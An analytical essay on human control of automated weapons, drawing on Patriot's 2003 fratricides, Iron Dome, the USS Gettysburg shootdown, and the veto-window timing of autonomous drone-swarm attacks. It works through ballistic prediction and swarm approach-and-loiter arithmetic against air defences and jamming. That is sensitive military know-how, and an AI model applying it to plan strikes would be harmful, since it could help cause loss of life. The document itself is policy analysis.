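Iron Dome has to protect whole towns with a limited stock of interceptors, so it begins by working out which rockets to ignore. Once a simple rocket's motor burns out, the rocket follows a curve that depends on its speed, its direction, gravity and the air. The radar measures its position several times, and the computer extends the curve to the ground. Ignoring air resistance, the calculation is:

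*time to impact = (climb speed + √(climb speed² + 2 × g × height)) ÷ g*

*distance to impact point = horizontal speed × time to impact*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose the radar detects a rocket 3,000 metres up, climbing at 200 metres per second and moving forward at 250. It will land 52 seconds later, about 13.1 km further on. Iron Dome prepares an interceptor if that point is in a town and does not fire if it is in a field.

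If the radar's measurement of horizontal speed is wrong by 1 per cent, the predicted impact point moves by about 130 metres, which can shift it from a field to a street. With ten seconds of flight left, the same error would move it by only 25 metres. Waiting improves the prediction but uses up time that the interceptor and the operator need. A cautious designer can allow for the error by drawing a margin around each town and treating rockets predicted to land there as threats.

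The people who draw that map choose which places to defend, and the computer applies their choice to each rocket. Ajey Lele, a retired Indian air force officer who spoke at the same ICRC meeting as Hall, explained that Iron Dome intercepts only the threats that its configuration ranks as high priority. By default, the system does not fire at a rocket bound for open ground. If it wrongly treated a rocket as bound for open ground, people would be left unprotected, and an operator who could only veto launches could not correct the error.

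Accounts differ on what Iron Dome's operator does when a rocket is heading for a town. Lele (2016) listed Iron Dome among systems that select and attack targets fully autonomously, which would put the human out of the loop. General Haimovich's remark after the 2018 launch that "we" had five seconds to decide implies that people had a decision to make. According to Bode and Watts (2021), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted Iron Dome among the systems a human can override, which would put the operator on the loop.

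The three may partly describe different things. Lele defined an autonomous system by what it does after people activate it, and added that autonomy comes in degrees and that complete autonomy could be considered a myth. Iron Dome's crews may also use different settings at different times. Watts told the British inquiry in 2023 that open sources generally cannot establish the operator's role in authorising a strike. He suggested that the American presentation on C-RAM could be a model for governments willing to publish more. Iron Dome is not firm evidence for or against a short veto window until Israel publishes something similar.

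The 2018 launch is the clearest error on record in these accounts. It began with an error in detection and classification, when the system mistook machine-gun fire for rockets. Accounts of the operator's role differ, so it is unclear whether people then approved the launch or failed to stop it. A veto could have saved the interceptors if someone had known that the objects were bullets, but a person with five seconds to look at the same radar data had little chance of finding out. A report from soldiers who could see or hear the gun would have helped more than a few extra seconds to study the radar data.

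### What the three systems share

All three systems look for a narrow set of physical signs. A mortar bomb follows a ballistic curve, and an anti-ship missile flies fast and low towards a ship. Few harmless objects do either. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons who also spoke at the ICRC meeting, suggested that existing weapons "detect" targets more than they select them, because they can fire only at things that match a stored description. But the radar can also find a match in something harmless, as happened with a cloud of chaff and a stream of bullets.

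Drones are making threats harder to identify, even in defence, because a slow drone has no distinctive ballistic path and the defender's own drones may be flying nearby. A system that fires on its own at drones would therefore need better identification than one that fires at mortar bombs. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the US Army's missile defence command, told a conference in August 2025 that he wanted systems that could identify a threat and choose the weapon to stop it by themselves, because swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm present defences.

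Each system also defends a known place, whether a ship, a base or a town. An object that is not heading there is usually no threat, so the computer can apply a simple test without identifying the object. People can also learn in advance who and what else is near the place. A C-RAM crew, for example, know the helicopter routes into their own base. Defense One points out that a ship in open water has few bystanders to hit, although Phalanx did once hit another ship, the *Missouri*.

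People exercise most of their control before a threat appears, when they choose the mode, draw the map, clear the airspace and position the gun. Experts disagree about whether that is enough. At the ICRC meeting, a military professor from the US Naval War College, speaking in a personal capacity, argued that people need not make a decision close to the time of the shot. He said they remain in control if they can reasonably predict what the weapon will do and that it will comply with the law. Bode and Watts hold that control at the moment of use is decisive. They want operators to understand how the system chooses targets, know the situation around it, and be able to question its choices as well as abort an engagement.

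The professor's argument fits these three systems fairly well, because a narrow target pattern and a fixed place make their behaviour easier to predict. The accidents with the chaff and the machine-gun fire happened when the systems encountered something that the people who chose the settings had not foreseen. Bode and Watts want a capable human present for such cases, but an operator could have done little in either one in the time available.

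No operator in the engagements described here vetoed a mistaken target in time. This does not prove that vetoes never work, because hitting a friendly ship leads to an inquiry, but there is no damage to investigate when an operator makes the gun drop a false track. Navies and armies may have logs of such vetoes. Without them, outsiders cannot calculate how often a supervisor with a few seconds to act catches an error.

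## Patriot's automatic mode and the aircraft it shot down

Outsiders know more about Patriot's mistakes than about those of Phalanx, C-RAM or Iron Dome because official inquiries followed two Patriot shootdowns that killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is also more like an attacking weapon than the other three systems in one respect, because its crews may have to decide whether to fire at an aircraft with people on board.

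John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years and warned the Army about the automatic mode long before the accidents. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains where that mode came from and why crews relied on it.

### The two modes

In either mode, Patriot's radar tracks an object, and its computer classifies the object based on how it is flying and whether it answers an identity check called identification friend or foe (IFF). For this check, the battery sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft should send back the right reply.

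In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out and ranks threats, but Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the computer also identifies the targets in semi-automatic mode, so an operator can approve a shot without independently identifying the target.

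According to Hawley, a Patriot operator can abort the missile in flight, so the veto window extends past launch. If an interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach its target, the crew have another 20 seconds to discover a mistake.

Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode was that a crew could let the process run or stop it, but could do little to steer it. The mode had few "decision leverage points", by which he meant places where an operator could influence the computer's reasoning during an engagement.

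### How automatic mode became the default

An engineer at one of Patriot's main contractors told Hawley that his colleagues had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was built to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Its computer ran most of the battle once someone gave permission to start.

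That made sense for Safeguard, because its commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error in a nuclear war and little other than missiles flies at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where its radar also picks up friendly aircraft, so its computer has many more chances to misidentify something.

Hawley took part in studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army first fielded it in January 1984. Some in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. The studies indicated that it should not be for aircraft and other conventional air threats, because the algorithms were "brittle", meaning that they handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in Patriot because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

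The Army changed its mind about automatic mode because of ballistic missiles. From 1988 it upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ones, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley accepts that they had good reason to, because such an engagement is too fast and complicated for a person to take part in every step. The number of Scuds Patriot stopped is disputed, but the Army was proud of the system after the war. Crews described near misses with friendly aircraft in automatic mode, but none of these led to a loss, and the Army's trust in the mode grew.

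In 1992 Hawley warned against this course in a paper summarising the research on people and automation. The Army did not act on the warning, and it put less experienced people in its crews and gave them less training. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that operators have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile.

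By then the Army had twice extended automatic fire beyond the conditions that first justified it. Automatic fire was first justified for nuclear war in space, then extended to Scuds in 1991, and then to routine use with many friendly aircraft in the air. Each use made the next easier to accept, and the precedent argument would work the same way for swarms used to attack.

### The RAF Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Both crew members died instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

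The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent towards the base. Their screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. Their rules of engagement let them fire at such a missile in self-defence, so they fired.

Several safeguards had already failed. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

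The identity check failed because of problems with both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. Coalition aircraft in Iraq identified themselves with an encrypted code, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could check Mode 4, but the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not check Mode 1 instead because it did not have the codes loaded. The Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the engagement.

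The crew also had limited information about other aircraft in the area. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had known more about the surrounding air traffic. The planners who wrote the return procedures hadn't allowed for the locations of the Patriot batteries, so the aircraft came into danger even though it flew at the published speeds and heights.

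That left the crew's own judgement, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the particular threats from Iraq. The Board found that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting for the radar to collect more data would therefore probably have saved the aircraft, even if the crew had not worked out what it was.

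According to the Board's summary, the crew launched the missile, but the summary does not include Patriot's mode. Kahn and colleagues write that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents and that a person confirmed the engagement. They are probably describing the Tornado, since the battery that later shot down the American F-18 was in automatic mode. If so, a person approved the launch, and the accident is evidence about hasty approval more than about firing by default. It also counts against the view that requiring approval is enough, because the crew relied on the computer's information when they approved the launch.

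### One minute or ten seconds

Accounts of the Tornado accident differ on how long the Patriot crew had. According to the Board, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, which proposes a minimum delay for some lethal decisions, puts the time from detecting the target to hitting it at less than ten seconds.

The Board's minute is how long the crew could have deliberated before they had to commit themselves, whereas ARI's ten seconds would cover the whole sequence, including tracking, classification, the IFF check, the decision and the interceptor's flight. The Tornado was at 17,938 feet, or nearly 5.5 km. Even if it was directly overhead, an interceptor averaging an assumed 1,000 metres per second would need at least about five and a half seconds to reach it, which would leave at most about four and a half seconds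 for everything else.

The Board's figure is more reliable because its investigators had the physical evidence and the witnesses, while ARI gives no source for its number. Even if the whole sequence did take less than ten seconds, the crew would have fired with most of their available minute unused.

ARI treats the accident as one in which the operator had too little time to override the machine. On the Board's account, the crew had time but had been trained not to use it. The supposed missile limited them to one minute at most, but the Army had chosen to teach crews to fire early. A longer window would have made little difference to a crew trained that way unless something also made them wait. The Board did not say how long they would have had to wait for the computer to correct itself.

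### The US Navy F-18

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. Hawley recounts that they left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no missile could launch until someone brought a launcher back to ready. The default therefore changed from firing to holding fire.

Later in the campaign, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer in charge of several batteries from the battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

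The missile was a PAC-3, a newer interceptor that destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker for the final approach. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile that was not there and found a US Navy F-18 instead. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

The improvised check failed because the battery was in automatic mode with a target already selected, so the order to make a launcher ready effectively gave permission to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have prepared the launcher. Requiring separate approval for the target, as semi-automatic mode does, would have been safer, though Hawley thinks that mode gives crews too little help against ballistic missiles.

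An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and had not done so. Hawley called this hindsight bias and thought the reprimand was unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The director had a few seconds in which the battery could still have aborted the missile, but a veto window is of little use to a supervisor who does not expect the weapon to fire. He hadn't intended to launch anything, so he first had to realise that a missile was in the air, then work out why, and only then question the track.

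### The Defense Science Board's findings

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The task force counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or coalition deaths. Any criticism of automatic operation has to take these results into account.

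The task force also identified three weaknesses behind the fratricides. Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. The different air defence systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, was poorly suited to the war it was in.

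That last finding rests on a comparison between friendly and hostile traffic. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The roughly 60 Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen eventually. The errors look far more common as a share of engagements, with Hawley counting two fratricides in eleven engagements.

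The task force said a largely automatic design would suit heavy missile attacks. But nine missiles in a month seldom required such a fast response, and friendly aircraft were flying every day. The task force recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted protected return corridors for aircraft. It expected later wars to be even harder because Patriot would have to deal with missiles and aircraft at the same time.

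### What changed afterwards

After the F-18 accident, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction did no harm. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

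The Army's own changes were more measured. It added oversight to the chain of decisions leading to a launch, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews how to question the computer's classification. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong.

He did not think the changes went far enough. Courses were not much longer, and routine transfers moved people out of Patriot crews before they became expert. In tests of later software, the same kinds of error still occurred, particularly when operators met something they had not practised. Bode and Watts similarly argue that, in air defence generally, expert concern has led to some tactical changes but no fundamental rethinking of the operator's "minimal but impossibly complex" role.

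### Why people supervise these systems poorly

Hawley's doubts go beyond the Army's training. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people can't reliably do it. Staying alert for hours while nothing happens is hard mental work, and the longer the machine performs well, the fewer checks the operator makes.

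When something goes wrong, an operator who has only been supervising must work out which aircraft are where and what the computer has been doing before judging whether to intervene, and the veto window may close first. An operator who had been making the decisions would already know this. Supervisors also get less practice at the task they must take over, so automation often increases the training they need, although organisations tend to expect it to reduce training.

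Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, and he was no longer sure what training would be adequate for a supervisor. American rules had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but in his experience this could mean little more than having somebody sit at the console.

His evidence is a long career, two fatal accidents, some operational tests and research on automation in other fields. It does not show how often supervisors miss errors. He acknowledged that specialists like him are good at predicting what kinds of mistakes will happen but very weak at predicting when or how many. But he had predicted the kinds of mistakes that would happen with Patriot in a 1992 paper, and a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that it had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

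Hawley wanted to keep the automatic mode because he thought a high level of automation was clearly necessary in a saturation attack, where many ballistic missiles arrive together. Operators who approve each engagement would fall behind, and missiles would get through. Operators who supervise too closely can cause the same problem by repeatedly holding the system back. Crews would have to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to examine its choices, and the Army would have to train them on difficult cases instead of rote drills.

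His argument gives an attacking force only a narrow precedent. He accepted automatic fire against many fast missiles that would overwhelm a human crew, and even then he thought the supervisor provided only weak protection against mistakes. Anyone who cites Patriot to justify a short veto window for a swarm would need to show that the attack puts similar pressure on the operator, and would still need another safeguard against misidentification.

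### Aegis and the Vincennes

More human control does not guarantee better decisions. The Navy's Aegis system has settings much like Patriot's, including one in which it fires unless a person stops it, but Kahn and colleagues found that the Navy prefers human judgement and trains its crews to be sceptical of the equipment. Yet the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships to carry Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

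The system on the *Vincennes* worked correctly that day. Its data showed an aircraft climbing, but the crew misread it under extreme stress and reported a military aircraft descending towards them. In 2003, by contrast, Patriot's crew accepted a wrong classification from their computer.

Human crews can also follow a default rule. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned that IFF equipment might be faulty, but told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and could not get the correct reply. That rule would endanger a friendly aircraft with broken equipment, as Patriot's rule endangered the Tornado. One disaster with each approach is too little evidence to establish which is safer.

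### Air defence fratricides from 2024 to 2026

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024, also carried Aegis, and its captain decided to shoot. Several of the failures of 2003 recurred. The ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, and according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the people on watch did not know it. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks.

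The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the watch was also changing over as the jets came back to their carrier, a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. The returning jets appeared as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

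The cruiser fired at two jets within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile struck, and the second missile passed about 100 feet from the other jet. The ship had also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored, so the crew's ability to stop shooting did not prevent the second launch.

The inquiry judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. It also found causes from well before that night. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and had taken no part in planning the air strikes that led to the jets' mission. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (people speaking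 up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake) on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group.

Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem also affected other types of ship, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Almost twenty years after the Defense Science Board complained about unreliable identification, an American crew had again fired at a friendly aircraft that their equipment failed to identify.

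In March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, three US F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested a ground battery. However, TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter jet shot them down. By September, public information still did not fully explain the misidentification, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

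Another American fighter, an F-16, was lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot ejected safely. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that CENTCOM blamed another US aircraft in its preliminary assessment and that a full investigation had begun. If these accounts are right, neither the Kuwaiti losses nor this one involved a ground-based or shipboard defence system, so they provide little evidence about how well operators supervise such systems.

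## What sets the time for a veto in a drone swarm attack

An attacker controls its own drones, unlike a ship's crew facing a missile, and can usually have them circle or turn back while a supervisor checks the target. The enemy can still limit the supervisor's time by moving, shooting at the drones, jamming their links or preparing to fire, and a short veto window is easiest to justify then.

### The stages of an attack

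A swarm attack has seven stages: launch, search, identification, allocation, announcement, final approach and impact. Before launch, the commander sets the search area, the kinds of target, how long the drones may search and what each should do if it loses contact. These settings restrict every later attack, just as a no-fire zone restricts a C-RAM gun, but there is no engagement to veto yet. The commander also decides how many drones one person will supervise.

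While the drones search, the supervisor can recall them or send them elsewhere. When a camera picks up a possible target, software compares the image with the kinds of object its developers trained it to recognise. This works only at fairly short range. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres, and 2 km in the best conditions.

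Allocation means choosing which drone attacks which target. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, describe in *NATO Drones* software that picks the best-placed drone based on location, payload and chances of survival. An operator then confirms the target. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that Ukrainian drone squads running software from the start-up Swarmer also determine among themselves which drone attacks first and when. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a Wall Street Journal account of a night mission in which three drones jointly determined when to strike. An operator who approves a target but leaves the timing to software may not know when the last chance to call off the attack will pass.

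The veto window opens when the software alerts the supervisor, and the designer decides when that happens. The software can send the alert as soon as it identifies a target, then work out the allocation while the supervisor assesses the target. Delaying the alert until allocation is complete, or until a drone starts its final approach, shortens the window.

The veto window closes at the last point where the drone can receive an order and still turn away. Some designs let the operator interrupt the final approach, and the maker of the Switchblade 300 says its drone is one of them. If a drone stops taking orders once the final approach begins, the window closes then, and an alert sent at that moment comes too late for the supervisor to veto the attack.

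### A hundred seconds or ten

For a drone that flies straight at a stationary target, the calculation is simple:

*veto window = waiting time + (announcement distance − break-off distance) ÷ approach speed*

The break-off distance is the shortest distance from the target at which the drone can still turn away if ordered to. Suppose this distance is close to zero and the drone flies at 20 metres per second without waiting. If the software announces the target when the drone is 2 km away, the supervisor has 100 seconds to object, compared with ten seconds if it announces the target at 200 metres. A break-off distance of 40 metres would shorten both times by two seconds.

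The enemy acts the same way in both cases, but the supervisor has 90 seconds less in the second because the designer placed the announcement 1.8 km closer to the target.

A designer can't always have a drone report its target from 2 km away, because the camera may not recognise anything at that distance. At the average combat range CSIS gives, 1 km, a drone flying straight at 20 m/s could report its target 50 seconds before impact. At the older range of 300 metres, it could do so 15 seconds before. The equipment sets these limits, but if software recognises a truck at 1 km and doesn't report it until 200 metres, the operator loses 40 of the 50 available seconds for no technical reason.

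Circling removes most of the remaining time pressure. Suppose a drone with a 30-minute battery finds the truck ten minutes after launch. It can circle at 1 km for five minutes while the supervisor studies the picture, then take 50 seconds to attack. That gives the supervisor almost six minutes to veto the attack, and a drone called off at the last moment would still have about 14 minutes of battery left.

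A short veto window is much worse when a supervisor has several targets to check at once. If a swarm announces five targets together at 2 km and the supervisor needs 20 seconds for each, the supervisor finishes the fifth just as the drones arrive. If it announces them at 200 metres, the drones arrive before the supervisor has finished the first. The software could hold each drone back until the supervisor is ready to check its target. If commanders want all the strikes to land together, because the first explosion warns everyone nearby, the supervisor can approve the targets one at a time and then release the drones together.

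### Limits that the enemy imposes

Parked trucks with cold engines are an easy case because the enemy is not limiting the time for a veto. When the enemy does limit it, the attacker may still be able to wait, withdraw the drones or have a person approve the target earlier. A short veto window is necessary only if the attacker has no acceptable way to do any of these.

A truck driving at 15 metres per second towards a wood 600 metres away will reach the trees in 40 seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second gains five metres on the truck every second, so from 100 metres behind it needs 20 seconds to catch up. That leaves the supervisor at most 20 seconds to veto the attack. From 1 km behind, the drone needs 200 seconds, so the truck reaches the wood first even with no time allowed for a veto.

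On a longer stretch of open road, the drone can follow the truck while the supervisor looks. The supervisor can also approve an attack on that truck early and let the drone keep tracking it. Early approval can go out of date, for instance if the truck pulls up beside a bus, so somebody should keep watching and be able to call off the attack. The drone can also withdraw, but that means letting the truck go.

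Longer windows let more targets escape. Suppose that 5 per cent of the remaining targets escape in every ten seconds of waiting. Out of 100 targets, five would escape during a ten-second window and about 26 during a one-minute window. Whether the additional 21 escapes are acceptable depends on how many mistakes the supervisor catches in the extra 50 seconds, what those mistakes would have hit, and how much harm the escaped targets go on to do. That harm may be small for a supply truck and large for a rocket launcher.

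Air defences limit how long a swarm can wait within their range. Suppose a gun with a range of 1 km destroys one drone every 15 seconds, and a commander with ten drones needs at least four to reach the target. The swarm can spend a little over 100 seconds within the gun's range before it loses too many drones. The final approach takes 50 seconds, which leaves less than a minute for a decision. The commander can avoid that limit by holding the drones outside the gun's range, where they can wait as long as their batteries allow.

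Drones may have to come within range of the gun to recognise the target, but they can then pull back while a person looks at the pictures. Flying 2 km away and back at 20 metres per second takes 200 seconds, a modest part of a half-hour battery life, though the enemy may use the time to hide. A separate reconnaissance drone with a better camera could also supply the pictures beforehand, so that a person approves the target before the attacking drones come near the gun.

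Drones also carry no crew, so air defence fire alone seldom makes waiting as dangerous as it is for a ship's crew under missile attack. SOFX (2026) reports that the LUCAS attack drone costs roughly $35,000, and that its Hivemind software immediately reroutes the surviving drones if air defences destroy others. A commander who loses several drones while checking a target may still lose the mission, and troops who depended on it may suffer.

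A supervisor who loses the link to a weapon through jamming has no veto, however long the window is. If the weapon fires by default, jamming moves the human from on the loop to out of the loop. Attackers have to plan for jamming. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon asked companies for swarms of at least four drones that can work where communications are denied, degraded, intermittent or limited, for use in Swarm Forge, a programme that tests drone swarms with American units.

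Waiting inside the jammed area helps a drone only if the link comes back. Withdrawing to where the link works also helps, as does approving the target before the drone enters the area. Fink and Westlake stress the quality of the information when the target is approved, since there may be little chance to correct it once communications begin to fail. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that after jamming cuts the link, only what people entered before launch still matters for liability. But a person can also approve a target while the drone is in flight, if the drone finds it before losing contact.

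Jamming is therefore a reason for earlier approval or, for those who accept the risk, for having no supervisor, but it is a poor reason for a short veto window. Suppose the link works for five seconds in every minute. A ten-second window would fall entirely between connections three times out of four. With a two-minute window, the swarm could send the picture on one connection and receive the veto on another.

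The case for a short veto window is strongest when an enemy weapon is about to fire. Suppose a rocket launcher stops at the roadside and needs 90 seconds to fire. A drone 1 km away takes 50 seconds to reach it, so the supervisor has at most 40 seconds to veto the strike. Waiting longer or withdrawing the drone could allow the rockets to kill people where they land. The enemy's actions set this time limit, as they do in a missile attack, so the strike is close to an act of defence.

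Even here a person can often decide earlier. A launcher is recognisable on the road before it stops, and a commander who approves the strike at that point only needs to confirm later that nothing around the launcher has changed. If the launcher drives out of a barn already loaded when the drone is 200 metres away, there may be no chance to decide earlier, so a ten-second window may be the most that is possible. The software would also have to distinguish a launcher that is about to fire from one that is only parked.

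A swarm's veto window can differ by target. The swarm could attack a launcher preparing to fire unless someone vetoes the strike within ten seconds, but wait for approval before attacking a truck. A designer who gives every target ten seconds because a few launchers require it is choosing that limit for the other targets, which do not require it.

### What tested and fielded drones do

None of the six cases below clearly used the disputed arrangement, in which a swarm attacks unless a supervisor objects within a short time. In most, either a person approved the target or nobody could intervene.

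| Case | Did a person approve the particular target? | Could a person veto the attack afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Auterion's live strike in Florida, January 2026 | Yes | Reportedly, while the link works |
| Auterion's demonstration in Maryland, reported August 2026 | Yes, by choosing aim points | Reportedly, while the link works |
| Swarm Forge trial, June 2026 | Approval required; commanders refused some targets | Unclear |
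| Swedish test, reported September 2026 | Unclear; the drone selected it | Unclear |
| Ten-drone attack near Bakhmut, 2024 | No, only the area | No |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | No, only the place | No |

Auterion makes software that lets one operator direct several drones. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of an article by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson, describes a demonstration she watched on a Maryland farm. Five small drones took off and faced an old British tank across a field. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's camera feed, picked five points on the tank, lifted a red safety cover and pressed one button. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each keeping to its own point, and hit the tank with chalk charges. They would have followed the tank if it had moved.

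At 20 metres per second, those 200 metres would take ten seconds, as in the example above. But here the person had already chosen the target, without a countdown. The demonstration suggests that a fast, autonomous final approach doesn't require a short veto window, because the operator can take as long as the situation allows before releasing the drones.

The company's earlier live strike followed a similar pattern. According to Auterion (2026), one operator in Florida assigned objectives to three drones and authorised the strikes, while software handled navigation, formation flying and final guidance. The explosives destroyed three targets, which InternetUA identifies as inflatable tanks. A Pentagon official would not tell DefenseScoop (2026) whether or how the swarm had used AI, so the account of the software's role comes mainly from its maker. *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting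 hundreds of UAVs in swarm* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes the same division of work at an exercise in Hawaii in November 2025, where an operator marked four vehicles and the drones engaged them independently.

In Auterion's announcement of the Florida strike, its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said that the purpose of large numbers of self-guided drones was to shorten the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. He wanted the time between decision and impact to be too brief for the enemy to respond. Shortening that time can leave more time before the decision. If the drones need ten seconds to strike instead of a minute, the operator can spend the other 50 seconds checking the target. But a faster strike also leaves less time to call off an approved attack if a civilian walks into view.

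According to an account reposted by MEXC, the operator can disarm the whole swarm at will, but each drone will still try to hit its target if it loses all communication. The account is second-hand. If it is accurate, the operator can veto the attack only while the link works, and a drone that loses the link attacks by default, though in these demonstrations a person would have chosen its target.

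The Pentagon's trials give some evidence that human approval catches mistakes. In the June 2026 round of Swarm Forge, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In an account relayed by InternetUA, an unnamed defence official said some companies' drones proposed attacking civilian white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the operating area. Military commanders refused the targets. The official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training to spot white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert.

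The official described people in these trials as "on the loop", because the drones could find and attack a target autonomously but a human commander confirmed the choice of target. If the drones could not attack without that confirmation, the commander was in the loop, and doing nothing would have been enough to prevent an attack on the pickups.

It was also a trial, with no enemy shooting at the commanders or hurrying them. The pickups were outside the operating area, so a simple boundary in the software should also have excluded them. The refusals show that people can catch a crude error when they have a picture to look at and the drones wait for an answer, but they don't show how often people would do so in combat.

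Ukraine has far more combat experience with such software. Meier told Bloomberg that drones with Auterion's technology had made 6,000 autonomous strikes there, flying singly rather than in swarms, and that software had helped identify the target in hundreds of these. He said a human commander always checks the target before the drone may strike, although the technology can already do the whole job without one. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces could not comment on the figures. Fink and Westlake write that Swarmer's software has been used in more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, and that an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage.

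*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that a drone in a Swedish test bombed a target it had selected itself, using a map that a person had drawn. The map is not a veto, because it was set in advance.

### Attacks without a human link

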